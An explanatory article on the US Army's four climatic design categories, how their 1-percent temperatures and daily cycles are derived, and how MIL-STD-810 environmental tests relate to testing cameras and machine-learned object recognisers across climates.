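# Army climatic design categories as a template for test coverage of machine-learned perception

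## What are the Army's climatic design categories, and why consider them for testing machine recognition?

The United States Army has long divided the world's land by temperature into four climatic design categories, hot, basic, cold and severe cold, and built its equipment to withstand the weather of the categories where it will be used. The figures here come from the Department of Defense's *Global Climatic Data for Developing Military Products* (1997), which engineers usually cite as MIL-HDBK-310. Hot includes the subtropical deserts and has a defining temperature of 49°C. The Army tests equipment for it at Yuma, Arizona. Basic covers most of the middle latitudes, with parts of southern Spain at its hot end, at 43°C. Cold, at −46°C, includes much of Mongolia, and severe cold, at −51°C, occurs in Siberia. Each temperature describes the worst month of the year in the harshest part of the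 category, not a record extreme.

The Army uses these categories because heat and cold make equipment fail. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *High- and Low-Temperature Tests of Vehicles* (1979), a procedure for trucks and tanks, lists past failures. In the cold, tyres and fan belts turned brittle, lubricants congealed, and rangefinders and fire-control computers performed badly. In the heat, brake fluid boiled and the sun bent gun barrels. Equipment also has to survive storage, so a battery must not burst when it freezes in a parked truck.

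Army Regulation (AR) 70-38 has had three editions, in 1969, 1979 and 2020. The four climatic design categories belong to the 1979 edition, *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Extreme Climatic Conditions*. It covers eight classes of combat materiel, from tanks to fuels, and one of them is optical equipment, which includes cameras. It does not mention software that learns to recognise objects from example images. Such software now works behind many cameras, and it can fail in surroundings missing from its examples. Testers must decide which surroundings to try, and the Army's categories look like a ready-made list.

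### How temperature came to define the categories

In 1942 the Army's Quartermaster Corps, its supply branch, formed an Environmental Protection Section under Major Paul Siple, a climatologist and Antarctic expert. Ryerson, Page and colleagues, in *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*, describe a team of meteorologists, geographers, foresters and soil scientists who put instruments on test sites and wrote reports matching places with similar climates. This work led to MIL-STD-210, a military standard for climatic extremes. Ryerson and colleagues date the standard to 1947 in their text and 1953 in their references. The later date is more likely, because in 1951 Sissenwine was still proposing values in *Climatic Extremes for Military Equipment*, a title the standard later took.

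These early schemes covered more than temperature. Sissenwine worked with seven stresses: heat and cold, humidity, precipitation, wind, penetration and abrasion, salt spray, and air pressure. AR 705-15, which the Army issued in 1952 for its own ground equipment, used tables by Sissenwine and Arnold Court and also covered rain, snow load, wind, and blowing sand and dust. A 1962 revision gave less weight to everything except temperature. The first edition of AR 70-38, in 1969, described eight climatic design types, chiefly by temperature and its daily cycle. Ryerson and colleagues report that, as a result, laboratories could readily reproduce these conditions in chambers, and testing moved away from natural sites.

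That account needs some qualification, because Ryerson and colleagues were presenting a replacement for the regulation and its reliance on chamber conditions was part of their complaint. The Test and Evaluation Command's policy was to test in chambers first and at natural sites afterwards. Field sites cost more, took longer, had fewer facilities and rarely reached the extreme temperature on the day of the test. Chambers could be large enough to drive vehicles in, such as the Air Force's climatic hangar at Eglin, Florida, which measured about 60 by 75 metres and ran from −54°C to 74°C. The command expected good chamber work to uncover practically every temperature fault, but it still sent vehicles on to Yuma for heat and to Fort Greely, Alaska, for cold. *Report of the Army Scientific Advisory Panel Ad Hoc Group* (Montgomery, Brock and colleagues, 1976) had also recommended using both chambers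 and natural sites. In 1951 Sissenwine had already wanted laboratory tests for routine evaluation and special outdoor sites for the final check.

Testing in natural environments continued, but the description of a climate narrowed. The U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Basic Environmental Concepts* (1974) identifies 21 natural and induced factors that significantly affect equipment, including terrain, fog and whiteout, and sand and dust. The severe days that represent the climatic design categories are described by only three factors, which are air temperature, humidity and solar radiation. The regulation covered conditions such as snow load and blowing snow separately.

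The 1979 edition stayed in force for four decades. Several attempts to broaden it failed when the Army's major commands reviewed them. The U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020) finally replaced it and added a framework of climate and terrain factors. Meanwhile, regional climates had been added to MIL-STD-210, one of the standards that all the services share. *How to Use MIL-STD-210C to Determine Climatic Design Requirements* (Tattelman, 1987) lists regional climatic information among the additions in that year's revision. MIL-HDBK-310 superseded the revised standard in 1997 and sets out the four land types for every service. It is guidance only, so contractors need not comply with it.

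### Four categories, eight daily cycles

Sources differ on how many climatic types the scheme has. Ryerson and colleagues count eight in the 1969 edition and seven in the 1979 edition. The Department of Defense lists four for land, plus one for coasts and open sea. The Test and Evaluation Command gives both "four" and "eight" in one appendix, and both are correct because the 1979 scheme has four categories that together contain eight daily cycles. A daily cycle is an hour-by-hour table of temperature, humidity and solar radiation that represents one severe day.

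The eight cycles are the older design types under new names. A vehicle specification, *MIL-T-62255C(AT)*, carries seven of the old numbered types, and they line up with the cycles in the command's procedure almost row for row:

| Older numbered type | Air temperature | Daily cycle in the 1979 scheme | Air temperature | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, hot-dry | 32 to 52°C | Hot-dry | 32 to 49°C | Hot |
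| 3, humid-hot coastal desert | 29 to 38°C | Hot-humid | 31 to 41°C | Hot |
| 5, intermediate hot-dry | 21 to 43°C | Basic hot | 30 to 43°C | Basic |
| 2, wet-hot | 21 to 35°C | Cyclic high humidity | 26 to 35°C | Basic |
| 1, wet-warm | about 24°C | Constant high humidity | about 24°C | Basic |
| 6, intermediate | −21 to −32°C | Basic cold | −21 to −32°C | Basic |
| 7, cold | −32 to −46°C | Cold | −37 to −46°C | Cold |
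| (not in the specification) | | Severe cold | −51°C | Severe cold |

The command issued its procedure in March 1979, some months before the regulation's official date, and cites the regulation as a 1978 document, so it may have worked from a draft. The names do agree with later usage. *Cold Regions Environmental Considerations* (2009), from the U.S. Army Cold Regions Test Center, refers to Cold and Severe Cold as design types of the 1979 edition. Ryerson and colleagues' count of seven may leave out severe cold, where the temperature hardly changes over 24 hours and there is no daily range to tabulate. MIL-HDBK-310 has nine cycles because the Department of Defense added a cold-wet cycle to Basic for damp winters near freezing, which are common in Western Europe.

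### What a recogniser is, and why its tester needs a list

Learned perception is software that detects or identifies objects after training on examples. To build a truck recogniser, a developer collects images, and people mark where the trucks are. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output on those images comes close to the marks. Nobody writes a rule for what a truck looks like. A tester then runs the recogniser on a test set, made up of marked images that were not used in training, and counts the trucks it finds, the trucks it misses and the false alarms.

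The resulting score holds for images like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Suppose every truck in the training images stood on summer grass. The model may have come to rely partly on the green around the truck, or on a dark outline against a bright field, and a summer test set would not reveal this. Results could be quite different for the same trucks in snow, at dusk, or against pale sand.

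Even with a large and varied test set, an average score can hide a failure. Suppose 1,000 test images each show one truck, 900 in summer and 100 in winter. If the recogniser finds 95 percent of the summer trucks and 40 percent of the winter ones, its overall score is 89.5 percent, even though it misses most of the winter trucks. The tester can discover this only by scoring winter separately, which requires having thought of winter beforehand.

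Coverage is the share of specified conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a test set contains. A test set with images from only the hot and basic categories covers two of the four categories, or 50 percent. The percentage depends on which conditions are specified. If fog is not among them, a test set with no foggy images can still reach 100 percent. A ready-made scheme is appealing because most of the difficulty in specifying coverage lies in choosing the conditions.

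### The case for borrowing the categories

The Army's categories have the advantage of being already agreed on. A developer who picks the test conditions for a recogniser has an incentive to pick the ones it handles well, and a buyer who objects has to argue each condition from scratch. The Army settled its list decades ago for other purposes, so the list favours neither side. The categories are also part of official equipment requirements. Under the 1979 edition, according to the Test and Evaluation Command, Basic is mandatory for all general-purpose equipment, and a vehicle's requirements document may add Hot, Cold or, rarely, Severe Cold.

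Requirements already use these categories. *MIL-T-62255C(AT)* requires a vehicle to run from 52°C down to −32°C, across climatic types 1 to 6, and down to −46°C if the buyer asks for it. If that vehicle carried a camera and a recogniser, its purchaser would already have stated the climates of use, and a test planner could adopt them without negotiating them again.

The scheme also assigns all land north of 60° south to one of four types, so it leaves out only Antarctica. With four types, a programme can feasibly gather images for each. A list of several hundred might describe the world better but leave most of its entries without images.

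The Army also has test sites. Ryerson and colleagues list centres at Fort Greely, Yuma, and Aberdeen in Maryland, and in the tropics in Hawaii, Panama and Honduras. Vehicles already go to these places, and a camera could collect images there during other trials. Climate has some effect on what the camera would see. The Cold Regions Test Center notes that in polar regions snow lies for six months or more with little or no melting.

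The sites also show a weakness in the scheme. Basic covers both the humid tropics and the temperate middle latitudes, so it includes rainforest in Panama and woodland in Maryland. Neither gets hot or cold enough to fall into another category, which is a good reason to use the same engine coolant in both. It is much less clear that a recogniser's tests should treat them as one condition. This matters because the Department of Defense describes Basic as by far the largest of the four land types, and as containing most of the places where combat is most likely.

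### Two questions that a climate test can confuse

For a camera with a recogniser to work in the cold, the camera, its housing and its computer must work in that climate, and the trained model must find the right objects in the scenes that occur there. These requirements overlap where weather spoils the picture itself, as when frost covers a lens, but otherwise they call for different evidence. A tester can put the camera in a chamber at −46°C to learn whether it starts, focuses and keeps its window clear, but the chamber doesn't contain the scenes the model will face outdoors. Recognition can be tested at room temperature by running the model on photographs from Fort Greely and checking how many trucks it finds in them.

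Some substitutions in the Test and Evaluation Command's procedure show how different the two questions are. To test whether a vehicle can bear a load of snow, testers put sandbags on it at a pressure of 960 pascals. In the main desert test, they heat the chamber evenly instead of simulating sunlight, because the sun's strength, spectrum and path across the sky were too difficult to reproduce. They heat it to 52°C for armoured vehicles and 60°C for trucks, which brings the metal to roughly the average temperature it would have reached in sunlight. Both substitutions are sensible engineering, because a roof responds to weight and an engine to heat, whatever the source. But a recogniser works from the image, and neither sandbags nor a heated chamber can reproduce the white surface of snow that hides edges and markings, or the glare and hard shadows of the desert sun.

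## How are the categories calculated, and what does a 1-percent value mean?

The temperatures that define the climatic design categories are calculated by counting hours. For heat, the 1-percent value is the temperature that the air at a weather station reaches or exceeds in roughly 1 percent of the hours in a month, averaged over the years. In a 31-day month, that is about 7 of 744 hours. The 10-percent value is a lower temperature, which the air reaches or exceeds in about 74 hours. For cold, the hours counted are those at or below the temperature. These definitions are in MIL-HDBK-310, a Department of Defense handbook. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, still lists the 1997 edition as current.

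Yuma, the Army's desert test site, has a long enough record to illustrate the calculation. *Unusual Extremes and Diurnal Cycles of Desert Heat Loads* (Gringorten and Sissenwine, 1970) uses hourly readings from the Weather Bureau station there for each July from 1949 to 1967. Those 19 Julys contain 14,136 hours, so the 1-percent value is roughly the 141st hottest reading, which is 44°C.

Much of the world has no hourly record as good as Yuma's, so the Department of Defense relied for its global figures on atlases that give statistical estimates of 1-, 5- and 10-percent temperatures for thousands of locations.

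### The worst month in the worst place

A 1-percent value is much rarer than its name suggests, partly because the percentage applies only to hours in the most severe month of the year. One percent of a month is about seven hours, or about 0.08 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. The same temperature may also occur in other months, but less often than in the worst one, so its share of the whole year is between 0.08 and 1 percent.

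*Method 502.7 Low Temperature*, the cold-test chapter of MIL-STD-810H, the military standard for laboratory environmental tests, defines the 1 percent inconsistently. In one paragraph it is a share of the hours in an average year, and in the next it is a share of the hours in the most extreme month. One percent of a year is 88 hours, about twelve times as long as 1 percent of a month. The monthly definition must be the right one, since the chapter's temperatures come from the 1979 edition of AR 70-38 and essentially match those in MIL-HDBK-310.

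For each category, the Department of Defense also uses the most severe part of the region, leaving out sites it considers anomalous, such as mountain tops. Mount Washington in New Hampshire has the highest wind speed in the handbook's surface records, but designers are not supposed to use that value.

The Hot category's 49°C is the 1-percent value in the Sahara, but a place belongs to the category if its own 1-percent value is above 43.3°C. Yuma only just qualifies, at 44°C, so the air there reaches 49°C much less than 1 percent of the time, even in July. This helps to explain Army testers' complaint that they seldom met the extreme temperature on the day of a field test.

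For the same reason, equipment that works at 49°C has a comfortable margin in most of the category. The air exceeds 49°C about 1 percent of the time in the hottest part of the Sahara during the hottest month, and less often or never in nearly all other places and months.

The 1 percent is a policy choice. According to the Department of Defense, building equipment for the worst weather ever recorded would often be too costly or technically impossible, so planners accept that conditions will exceed the equipment's limits a small part of the time. The department takes its recommended percentages from a memorandum that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the Secretary of Defense in August 1969. An agency buying equipment may choose a different percentage.

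The temperature was also partly a matter of agreement. Gringorten and Sissenwine cite an estimate of 51°C for the 1-percent value in Death Valley, California, but they built their severe desert day around 49°C and give the Joint Chiefs' memorandum as the reason. The difference is small for an engine, but it means a test planner shouldn't treat 49°C as an exact property of the world's deserts.

### The defining temperatures

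The Department of Defense attaches a frequency to each category's temperature:

| Category | Defining temperature | Frequency of occurrence in the worst month |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 49°C | 1 percent |
| Basic | 43.3°C at the hot end, −31.7°C at the cold end | 1 percent at each end |
| Cold | −45.6°C | 1 percent |
| Severe cold | −51°C | 20 percent |

The odd decimals come from converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The original temperatures are 120, 110, −25, −50 and −60°F. These round numbers suggest that the boundaries are conventions rather than natural breaks between climates. Two towns on either side of the 43.3°C line could have almost the same weather.

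Severe cold is the only category with a 20-percent value. The coldest areas outside Antarctica are the middle of the Greenland ice cap and a part of Siberia between 62° and 68° north. For these areas, the Department of Defense gives a 1-percent value of −61°C, a 5-percent value of −57°C, a 10-percent value of −54°C and a 20-percent value of −51°C. It added the 20-percent value because the lower temperatures occur only over a limited area. Designing every vehicle in the category for −61°C would add cost for conditions that few of them could ever encounter. *Method 502.7 Low Temperature* also warns that ignoring frequency may create an "unrealistic overtest", and it recommends 20 percent for most equipment with normal development costs.

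The temperature may have been chosen before the percentage. According to *Duration and Unusual Extremes of Cold* (1970), also by Gringorten, guidance from the Joint Chiefs had established −51°C as the temperature at which equipment should still operate. He then studied how long such cold lasts and found that −51°C was the 20-percent value for cold persisting through 12 hours in the coldest part of Siberia.

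Twenty percent of a 31-day month is 149 hours, or a little over six days, so a vehicle that just meets the severe cold requirement could be outside its limits for that long in a Siberian January. Those days can be continuous, because the sun has almost no effect in such cold and the warmest hour of the day is only about 3°C above the percentile temperature. In desert heat, by contrast, the daily peak lasts only a couple of hours, so the 7 hours at or above 49°C are spread over perhaps three or four afternoons.

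The mixture of percentages also makes the table understate the difference between Cold and severe cold. On the same 1-percent measure, Cold ends at −45.6°C and severe cold at −61°C, which is about 15°C lower, but the table makes the difference look like only about 5°C.

### Rain, and extremes rarer than 1 percent

For rain, the Department of Defense recommends a stricter value of 0.5 percent, or just under 4 hours in the worst month, because very heavy rain falls over large parts of the tropics and can be a problem in many months of the year. The 0.5-percent rate is 0.6 mm a minute, or 36 mm an hour if it continued, and comes from data for two places in north-eastern Brazil and for Cherrapunji in India. The rate rises to 1.4 mm a minute at 0.1 percent and 2.8 mm a minute at 0.01 percent. These rates are also estimates, because most stations record only the total over three hours or more,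 so analysts had to infer the one-minute rates with a statistical model.

Some equipment must be designed for rarer extremes than these percentages cover. A truck that stops in extreme heat may start again in the evening, but a single hot afternoon could make some ammunition permanently dangerous. For such items the Department of Defense provides long-term extremes, which it expects to occur at least once, for up to three hours, in 10, 30 or 60 years. These are 53, 54 and 55°C in the hottest part of the world and −65, −67 and −69°C in the coldest.

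The 60-year cold value is lower than the record of −68°C at Verkhoyansk and Oymyakon in Siberia. This is possible because analysts extrapolated it from 16 years of data at Oymyakon. The hot values come from 57 years of data for Death Valley, which again stands in for the Sahara.

The 60-year value is less likely to occur than "expects" suggests. The Department of Defense equates it with an older measure, a value that has a 10 percent risk of occurring in ten years. If the risk is the same in each decade and the decades are independent, the chance of avoiding that temperature for six decades is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 47 percent.

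### A severe day in the desert

Designing for heat requires more than a single temperature, because the sun warms equipment well above the air temperature and the equipment cools at night. Each category therefore has one or more daily cycles. In the hot-dry cycle, the air is coolest at 6 a.m., at 32°C, and reaches 41°C by 10 a.m. Sunlight peaks around noon at 1,120 watts per square metre, but the air keeps warming until 4 p.m., when it reaches 49°C. At midnight it is still 37°C. Relative humidity falls from 8 percent at dawn to 3 percent in the afternoon, and the wind stays between 3 and 4 metres per second.

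Gringorten and Sissenwine assembled this day instead of taking it from a weather station's records, because the hottest places lacked the hourly data they needed. They had no hourly observations for the Sahara. Death Valley had daily highs and lows going back to 1911, but its only known hourly record covered the summer of 1949. Yuma had many years of hourly readings but was not hot enough.

The new cycle therefore takes its hourly pattern from Yuma and its daily temperature range from Death Valley. The pattern is based on the 20 hottest July days in Yuma's records and shows how far each hour fell below the day's peak, as a fraction of the daily range. At 8 in the morning the fraction was 0.84. On Death Valley's hottest days the range was about 16°C, so the 8 a.m. temperature in the new cycle is the 49°C peak minus 0.84 times 16°C, or between 35 and 36°C. The table lists 35°C after some smoothing.

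For wind, they adjusted the Yuma pattern to Death Valley's lower speeds. For humidity, they used a dozen afternoon observations made over sand dunes in August 1950, with a median of 4 percent. Other parts of Death Valley were moister, but they chose the dry figure because drying does the most damage in extreme heat. The resulting day is sensible for testing a vehicle's tolerance of heat, but no one could photograph it because it is a composite of several places.

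MIL-HDBK-310 has nine daily cycles:

| Category | Daily cycle | Air temperature | Relative humidity | Strongest sunlight (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot-dry | 32 to 49°C | 3 to 8% | 1,120 |
| Hot | Hot-humid | 31 to 41°C | 60 to 88% | 1,080 |
| Basic | Basic hot | 30 to 43°C | 14 to 44% | 1,120 |
| Basic | Variable high humidity | 26 to 35°C | 74 to 100% | 970 |
| Basic | Constant high humidity | 24°C | 95 to 100% | Negligible |
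| Basic | Cold-wet | −4 to 2°C | 95 to 100% | Negligible |
| Basic | Basic cold | −32 to −21°C | Near 100% | Negligible |
| Cold | Cold | −46 to −37°C | Near 100% | Negligible |
| Severe cold | Severe cold (no hourly table) | About −51°C | Near 100% | Negligible |

The variable high humidity cycle, which the Army's 1979 scheme calls cyclic high humidity, represents open ground in the tropics, where equipment gets wet and dries out again. Constant high humidity represents the floor of a tropical forest under thick cloud, where equipment may stay wet for days.

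The table includes sunlight as a source of heat. The hot-dry and basic hot cycles have the same sunlight in every hour, although they belong to different categories. Five of the nine cycles have almost none. None of the cycles specifies the direction of the light or the length of the shadows.

The Basic category is mild only in temperature. According to the Department of Defense, it has the world's most severe wind, rain, hail, and sand and dust, and the most frequent changes between freezing and thawing. The worst snow loads and ice occur in the Cold category. None of these conditions affects which category a place falls into.

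### Limits on using the figures

The Department of Defense warns in its handbook that the climatic data "are not design or test criteria". The data describe the outside air, and a designer still has to work out how that air, together with the sun and the surrounding vehicle, will affect a particular component. The department also tells users to consult MIL-STD-810 before basing a chamber test on any of the values. The handbook does not cover induced conditions, such as the heat inside a closed container. It also does not cover the climate of specific locations, for which users have to ask their service's own specialists.

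The temperatures are for air in the shade, about 1.5 metres above the ground. In strong sun the ground is 15 to 30°C hotter, so on a 49°C afternoon it could be 64 to 79°C. In severe cold, the air within a few centimetres of the snow can be 4 or 5°C colder than the official reading. A thermal camera, which detects the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, would respond to the ground and the truck, and the handbook's daily cycles have no column for either.

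Values for different kinds of weather need not occur together. The 1-percent wind is about 22 metres a second and comes from northern Scotland in December, while the 1-percent temperature comes from the Sahara in summer. A test that combined the two would represent a climate that doesn't exist. The daily cycles avoid this problem for temperature, humidity and sunlight, because each cycle is meant to represent a plausible day.

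### Where frequency of occurrence gives out

Counting hours works well for temperature, which stations measure regularly and which can nearly always go a little higher or lower, but less well for relative humidity, which has a maximum of 100 percent. In many tropical areas even the 5-percent value is already 100 percent, so the Department of Defense calls a 1-percent value meaningless for design and supplies a typical humid day instead.

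For sand and dust it gives up percentages altogether, and describes frequency of occurrence as "not applicable". Weather stations do not observe dust as a climatic element, and most of the dust that reaches military equipment comes from vehicles and aircraft. The designer chooses among three concentrations:

- 0.177 grams per cubic metre, for equipment that will meet only natural dust;
- 1.06 grams per cubic metre, for equipment near moving ground vehicles;
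- 2.19 grams per cubic metre, for equipment close to aircraft over unpaved ground, such as a hovering helicopter.

The helicopter figure is about twelve times the natural one. The right concentration depends much more on what is moving nearby than on the climate, and any of the three could apply to the same stretch of desert. The Department of Defense concedes that the extremes are not truly climatic and do not belong in a climatic standard, but it included them because designers need them and probably would not find them anywhere else.

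Weather stations have not routinely measured ice, so analysts used engineers' reports of collapsed structures, many of them towers on the coast of eastern Canada, to estimate how much ice and wind had brought them down. The design values are for a storm that occurs about once in ten years, and include 75 mm of glaze, the clear ice that freezing rain leaves. The Department of Defense admits that the values were not objectively derived. Snow loads also use a one-year-in-ten standard, because a shelter has to stay up through the whole winter and a percentage of hours would not help in designing its roof.

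A freeze-thaw cycle occurs on any day when the temperature crosses the freezing point. The recommended figure is 20 cycles in the worst month, as in the lowlands of central Germany. High mountains in the tropics can have 337 such days a year, but the Department of Defense treats these areas as anomalous unless the equipment is specifically for use there.

The handbook's section on worldwide surface conditions has 22 headings, including high temperature, hail, ozone and freeze-thaw cycles, but none for fog, haze or visibility. Fog comes up only in passing, as air at 100 percent humidity, as a source of ice, and as weather that accompanies freezing and thawing. The omission is understandable in a book for equipment designers, because fog does little to a truck except wet it. But a tester may need to know how many hours in the worst month a camera could not see a truck 500 metres away, and none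 of the four categories includes that figure.

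## What does a MIL-STD-810 test show about a camera and its recogniser?

A MIL-STD-810 test shows whether equipment works during or after a controlled exposure to heat, cold, damp, dust or ice. A camera with a recogniser can pass if the picture stays clear and the computer keeps running the model, so accuracy on real scenes needs separate evidence. Heat and moisture do affect recognition by acting on the lens, the detector and the processor, and a well-planned chamber test can find the resulting faults.

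The current version of the standard is the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*, revision H with Change 1 (2022). Revision H appeared in 2019. GUS, a German association for environmental testing, listed an introductory course on it for June 2026.

### Choosing tests from the item's expected life

Engineers tailor the tests in MIL-STD-810, a Department of Defense standard, to each item instead of running a fixed set. They write a life cycle environmental profile, which describes what the item will go through from the factory onwards, and then pick the methods, temperatures and durations that match it. A vehicle camera might cross a desert in a shipping container, wait for months in a depot, stand behind glass in a parked vehicle and then have to work at midday. Each stage calls for a different test, but a camera that stays in an air-conditioned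 shelter could skip some of them.

Users were slow to adopt tailoring. *Treatise Helps Users Interpret and Apply MIL-STD-810*, a 2005 article in the Journal of the IEST, traces the practice's history through the work of Herbert Egbert, an engineer who helped write several revisions of the standard. The first edition, in 1962, had one sentence allowing users to adapt the tests, and few did. The standard did not explain how to adapt them until a 1983 revision.

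Early versions of the MIL-STD-810 humidity test kept equipment at 71°C and 95 percent humidity. Egbert considered these conditions unrealistic, and manufacturers complained that they were designing equipment to pass the test instead of to survive outdoors. The 1983 revision added more natural cycles. A tropical rainy season lasts six months, but nobody wanted a test that long, so the working group arbitrarily chose shorter durations. These proved too short to stress the equipment properly, and the 2000 revision dropped the natural cycles. Revision H includes them again, according to *MIL-STD-810 Humidity Testing* by Delserro Engineering Solutions, a test laboratory. Delserro describes the humidity method as a way to reveal potential problems, not as an attempt to duplicate the real environment.

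Because of tailoring, a claim that a camera "passed MIL-STD-810" means little by itself. A buyer needs to know which methods the laboratory used, at what temperatures, for how long, and what it counted as working.

### The temperatures in the chamber

The heat test is in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H Method 501.7 High Temperature*, and the cold test is in *Method 502.7 Low Temperature*. Both methods take their temperatures from the 1979 edition of AR 70-38. They give one range for the outside air and another for induced conditions, which are the air temperatures around equipment in storage, transit or standby.

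| Daily cycle | Outside air | Induced conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dry | 32 to 49°C | 33 to 71°C |
| Basic hot | 30 to 43°C | 30 to 63°C |
| Basic cold | −21 to −32°C | −25 to −33°C |
| Cold | −37 to −46°C | −37 to −46°C |
| Severe cold | −51°C | −51°C |

In the first two rows, the columns differ because the sun heats the air in enclosed spaces. At 3 p.m. in the hot-dry cycle, the outside air is 48°C, but the air around stored equipment is 71°C. By 1 a.m. both are 35°C. In the cold categories there is little or no sun, so the two columns are nearly the same.

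Even 71°C may be too low for a camera behind a windscreen. The Department of Defense gives a range of 71 to 85°C for equipment in closed compartments with transparent panels, such as cockpits. It also warns that motors, power supplies and dense electronics can heat the air around an item almost constantly, so the daily temperature cycle hardly matters. A recogniser's own processor could have this effect inside a small sealed housing.

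Method 501.7 leaves out the hot-humid cycle, which peaks at only 41°C. The humidity test covers that cycle, so a camera meant for use across the whole Hot category needs both tests.

### The high-temperature test, step by step

At room temperature, testers inspect the item, attach temperature sensors and run it to get a baseline. If it does not work properly, they fix it before heating starts. The life cycle profile determines which of the three procedures apply.

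The storage procedure tests whether heat damages an item that is switched off. Testers put the item in the chamber as it would be stored, perhaps in its transit case, and run at least seven 24-hour cycles. The temperature peaks for about an hour in each cycle, so seven cycles give about seven hours at the peak, to match the 1-percent value. The testers let the item return to room temperature before they inspect it and switch it on, so the procedure doesn't show whether it works while hot.

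In the operation procedure, testers put the item through at least three daily cycles and operate it when it is hottest. That may be later than the hottest hour in the chamber, because a heavy item warms slowly. Testers use the operating modes that draw the most power, since these produce the most heat. They keep the air speed around the item at or below 1.7 metres per second, because a strong draught would cool it unrealistically. If the check takes longer than 15 minutes, they must restore the test conditions before continuing.

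Testers can also hold the chamber at one temperature, but the Department of Defense allows this only for items near a heat source and for verifying operation at a particular temperature. They wait at least two hours after the item's temperature steadies, so that parts without sensors also warm through.

The third procedure, tactical standby to operational, is for equipment that has been sitting in the sun and must work soon after someone switches it on. Testers heat the item to the highest temperature it would reach while waiting, hold it there for at least two hours after it stabilises, and then cool the chamber to the highest operating temperature at 2°C a minute or faster. They operate the item as soon as the chamber air reaches that temperature, and record how long it takes to become operational. Cooling from 71°C to 49°C at that rate takes at most 11 minutes, so the inside of a camera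 would probably still be well above 49°C, as it would be just after a crew opened the hatches of a parked vehicle.

If the item fails during a check, the preferred remedy is to restart from the first step with a new item. The test plan, not the method, has to define failure for the particular product, including how much loss of performance is acceptable at the extreme. For a pump, the criterion might be a flow rate. For a recogniser, somebody has to decide whether "working" means that the screen shows a picture, that boxes appear around objects, or that the boxes match those the model drew at room temperature. Only the last criterion would reveal a slightly blurred lens that makes the model miss small targets.

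The method also covers only even heating, for months at most. To test the effects of years of heat, the Department of Defense advises using the natural environment. If direct sun makes one side of an item much hotter than the other, testers should use the solar method, preferably before this one, to find out how hot the item gets.

### The other climate tests

Seven more methods cover most of the weather a camera would be exposed to. The exposure times for sand and dust are from ATS, a testing company, and the ice thicknesses are the ones that Dayton T. Brown, another testing company, offers in *Ice/Freezing Rain Testing*.

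| Method | What the item is exposed to | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature (502) | Steady cold, usually at the lowest value in the range | Operation in the cold, damage from storage, and whether people in heavy clothing can handle the item |
| Solar radiation (505) | Simulated sunlight | Heating and uneven expansion, or damage from ultraviolet light |
| Rain (506) | Wind-driven rain, spray or dripping water | Leaks, and operation during or after wetting |
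| Humidity (507) | Warm, damp air in repeated cycles | Signs of moisture problems, such as corrosion and electrical faults |
| Sand and dust (510) | Blowing dust for 6 hours, blowing sand for 90 minutes | Abrasion, clogging, dust inside the item, and operation afterwards |
| Icing and freezing rain (521) | A coat of ice, from about 3 to 100 mm thick | Operation under ice, and whether de-icing works |
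| Freeze-thaw (524) | Repeated crossings of the freezing point, or moves between cold and warm, damp air | Damage from freezing water, and fogging |

In the cold test, the Department of Defense requires four hours of storage for ordinary equipment once its temperature is steady, but at least 24 hours for glass held in place by a mount, as in a lens assembly. The longer period is needed because such glass can crack under a steady load after a delay. Some glass cracks this way only if it has already been through other tests, so the order of testing can determine whether the fault appears.

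Delserro Engineering Solutions' *MIL-STD-810 Solar (Sunshine) Radiation Testing* lists loss of calibration as an effect of solar heating. Dust can interfere with optics and cause overheating by restricting ventilation, according to CP North America's *MIL-STD-810G Part 12 Sand and Dust Method 510.5*, which describes the standard's previous revision. Equipment too large for a dust chamber can be tested at an outdoor facility under an Army procedure, *TOP 1-2-621* (2009).

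### How heat and moisture reach the recogniser

A recogniser receives only numbers, so climate can affect it through the hardware either by changing the numbers in the image or by changing how fast the computer processes them. Textbook physical constants are enough to estimate the size of several effects for simple designs. A well-made camera will compensate for much of what follows, and the chamber test checks that compensation.

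Many thermal cameras have germanium lenses, which bend infrared more strongly as they warm. Germanium's refractive index is about 4 and rises by about 0.0004 per degree. The focal length of a simple 100 mm germanium lens therefore shortens by about 0.013 mm per degree, or 0.37 mm between 20°C and 49°C. At f/1.4, the image stays sharp only within about 0.04 mm of the correct focus. Without compensation, a single point would spread into a disc 0.26 mm wide, or about 22 pixels on a detector with 12-micrometre pixels, and a distant truck 30 pixels long would become a smudge. Designers avoid this by combining lens materials whose changes cancel out, or by moving a lens as the temperature changes.

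The silicon sensor in an ordinary daylight camera builds up a small signal even in the dark. This dark current roughly doubles with every 7°C of warming, so it is about 18 times as large at 49°C as at 20°C. The random noise it adds grows with the square root of the current, so it is about four times as large. This hardly matters in bright sun, because the light from the scene is much stronger, but at dusk the noise could hide a dark vehicle against dark ground.

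**Infrared calibration.** The detector in an uncooled thermal camera absorbs radiation from the inside of the camera as well as from the scene. With an f/1 lens, about a fifth of the radiation reaching the front of the detector comes through the lens. Warming the housing by 1°C can change the signal about as much as warming the whole scene by 4°C. Cameras correct for this by closing a shutter from time to time and resetting every pixel against its uniform surface. Between corrections, the image can drift and develop blotches or stripes.

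This drift depends on how fast the temperature changes, so a camera that has spent hours at a steady 49°C drifts little. The standby procedure disturbs the calibration much more, because the camera cools rapidly while it is producing images. A laboratory that tested only at a constant temperature could miss the fault.

A camera window fogs when it is colder than the dew point of the surrounding air. At 31°C and 88 percent humidity, the damp end of the hot-humid cycle, the dew point is about 29°C, so a window at 22°C would fog as soon as the crew took the camera out of an air-conditioned vehicle. On a hot-dry afternoon, at 49°C and 3 percent humidity, the dew point is about −7°C and the same window would stay clear. Both cycles belong to the Hot category, but only the hot-humid cycle would reveal a fogging problem.

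A wet window is worse for a thermal camera than for a daylight one. A film of water 0.05 mm thick is transparent to the eye but absorbs more than 90 percent of the infrared that most uncooled thermal cameras use. Ice is also worse for a thermal camera. CP North America distinguishes rime, which is white or milky, from glaze, which is hard and generally clear. A daylight camera might see something through thin glaze, but 3 mm of either kind of ice blocks a thermal camera's view.

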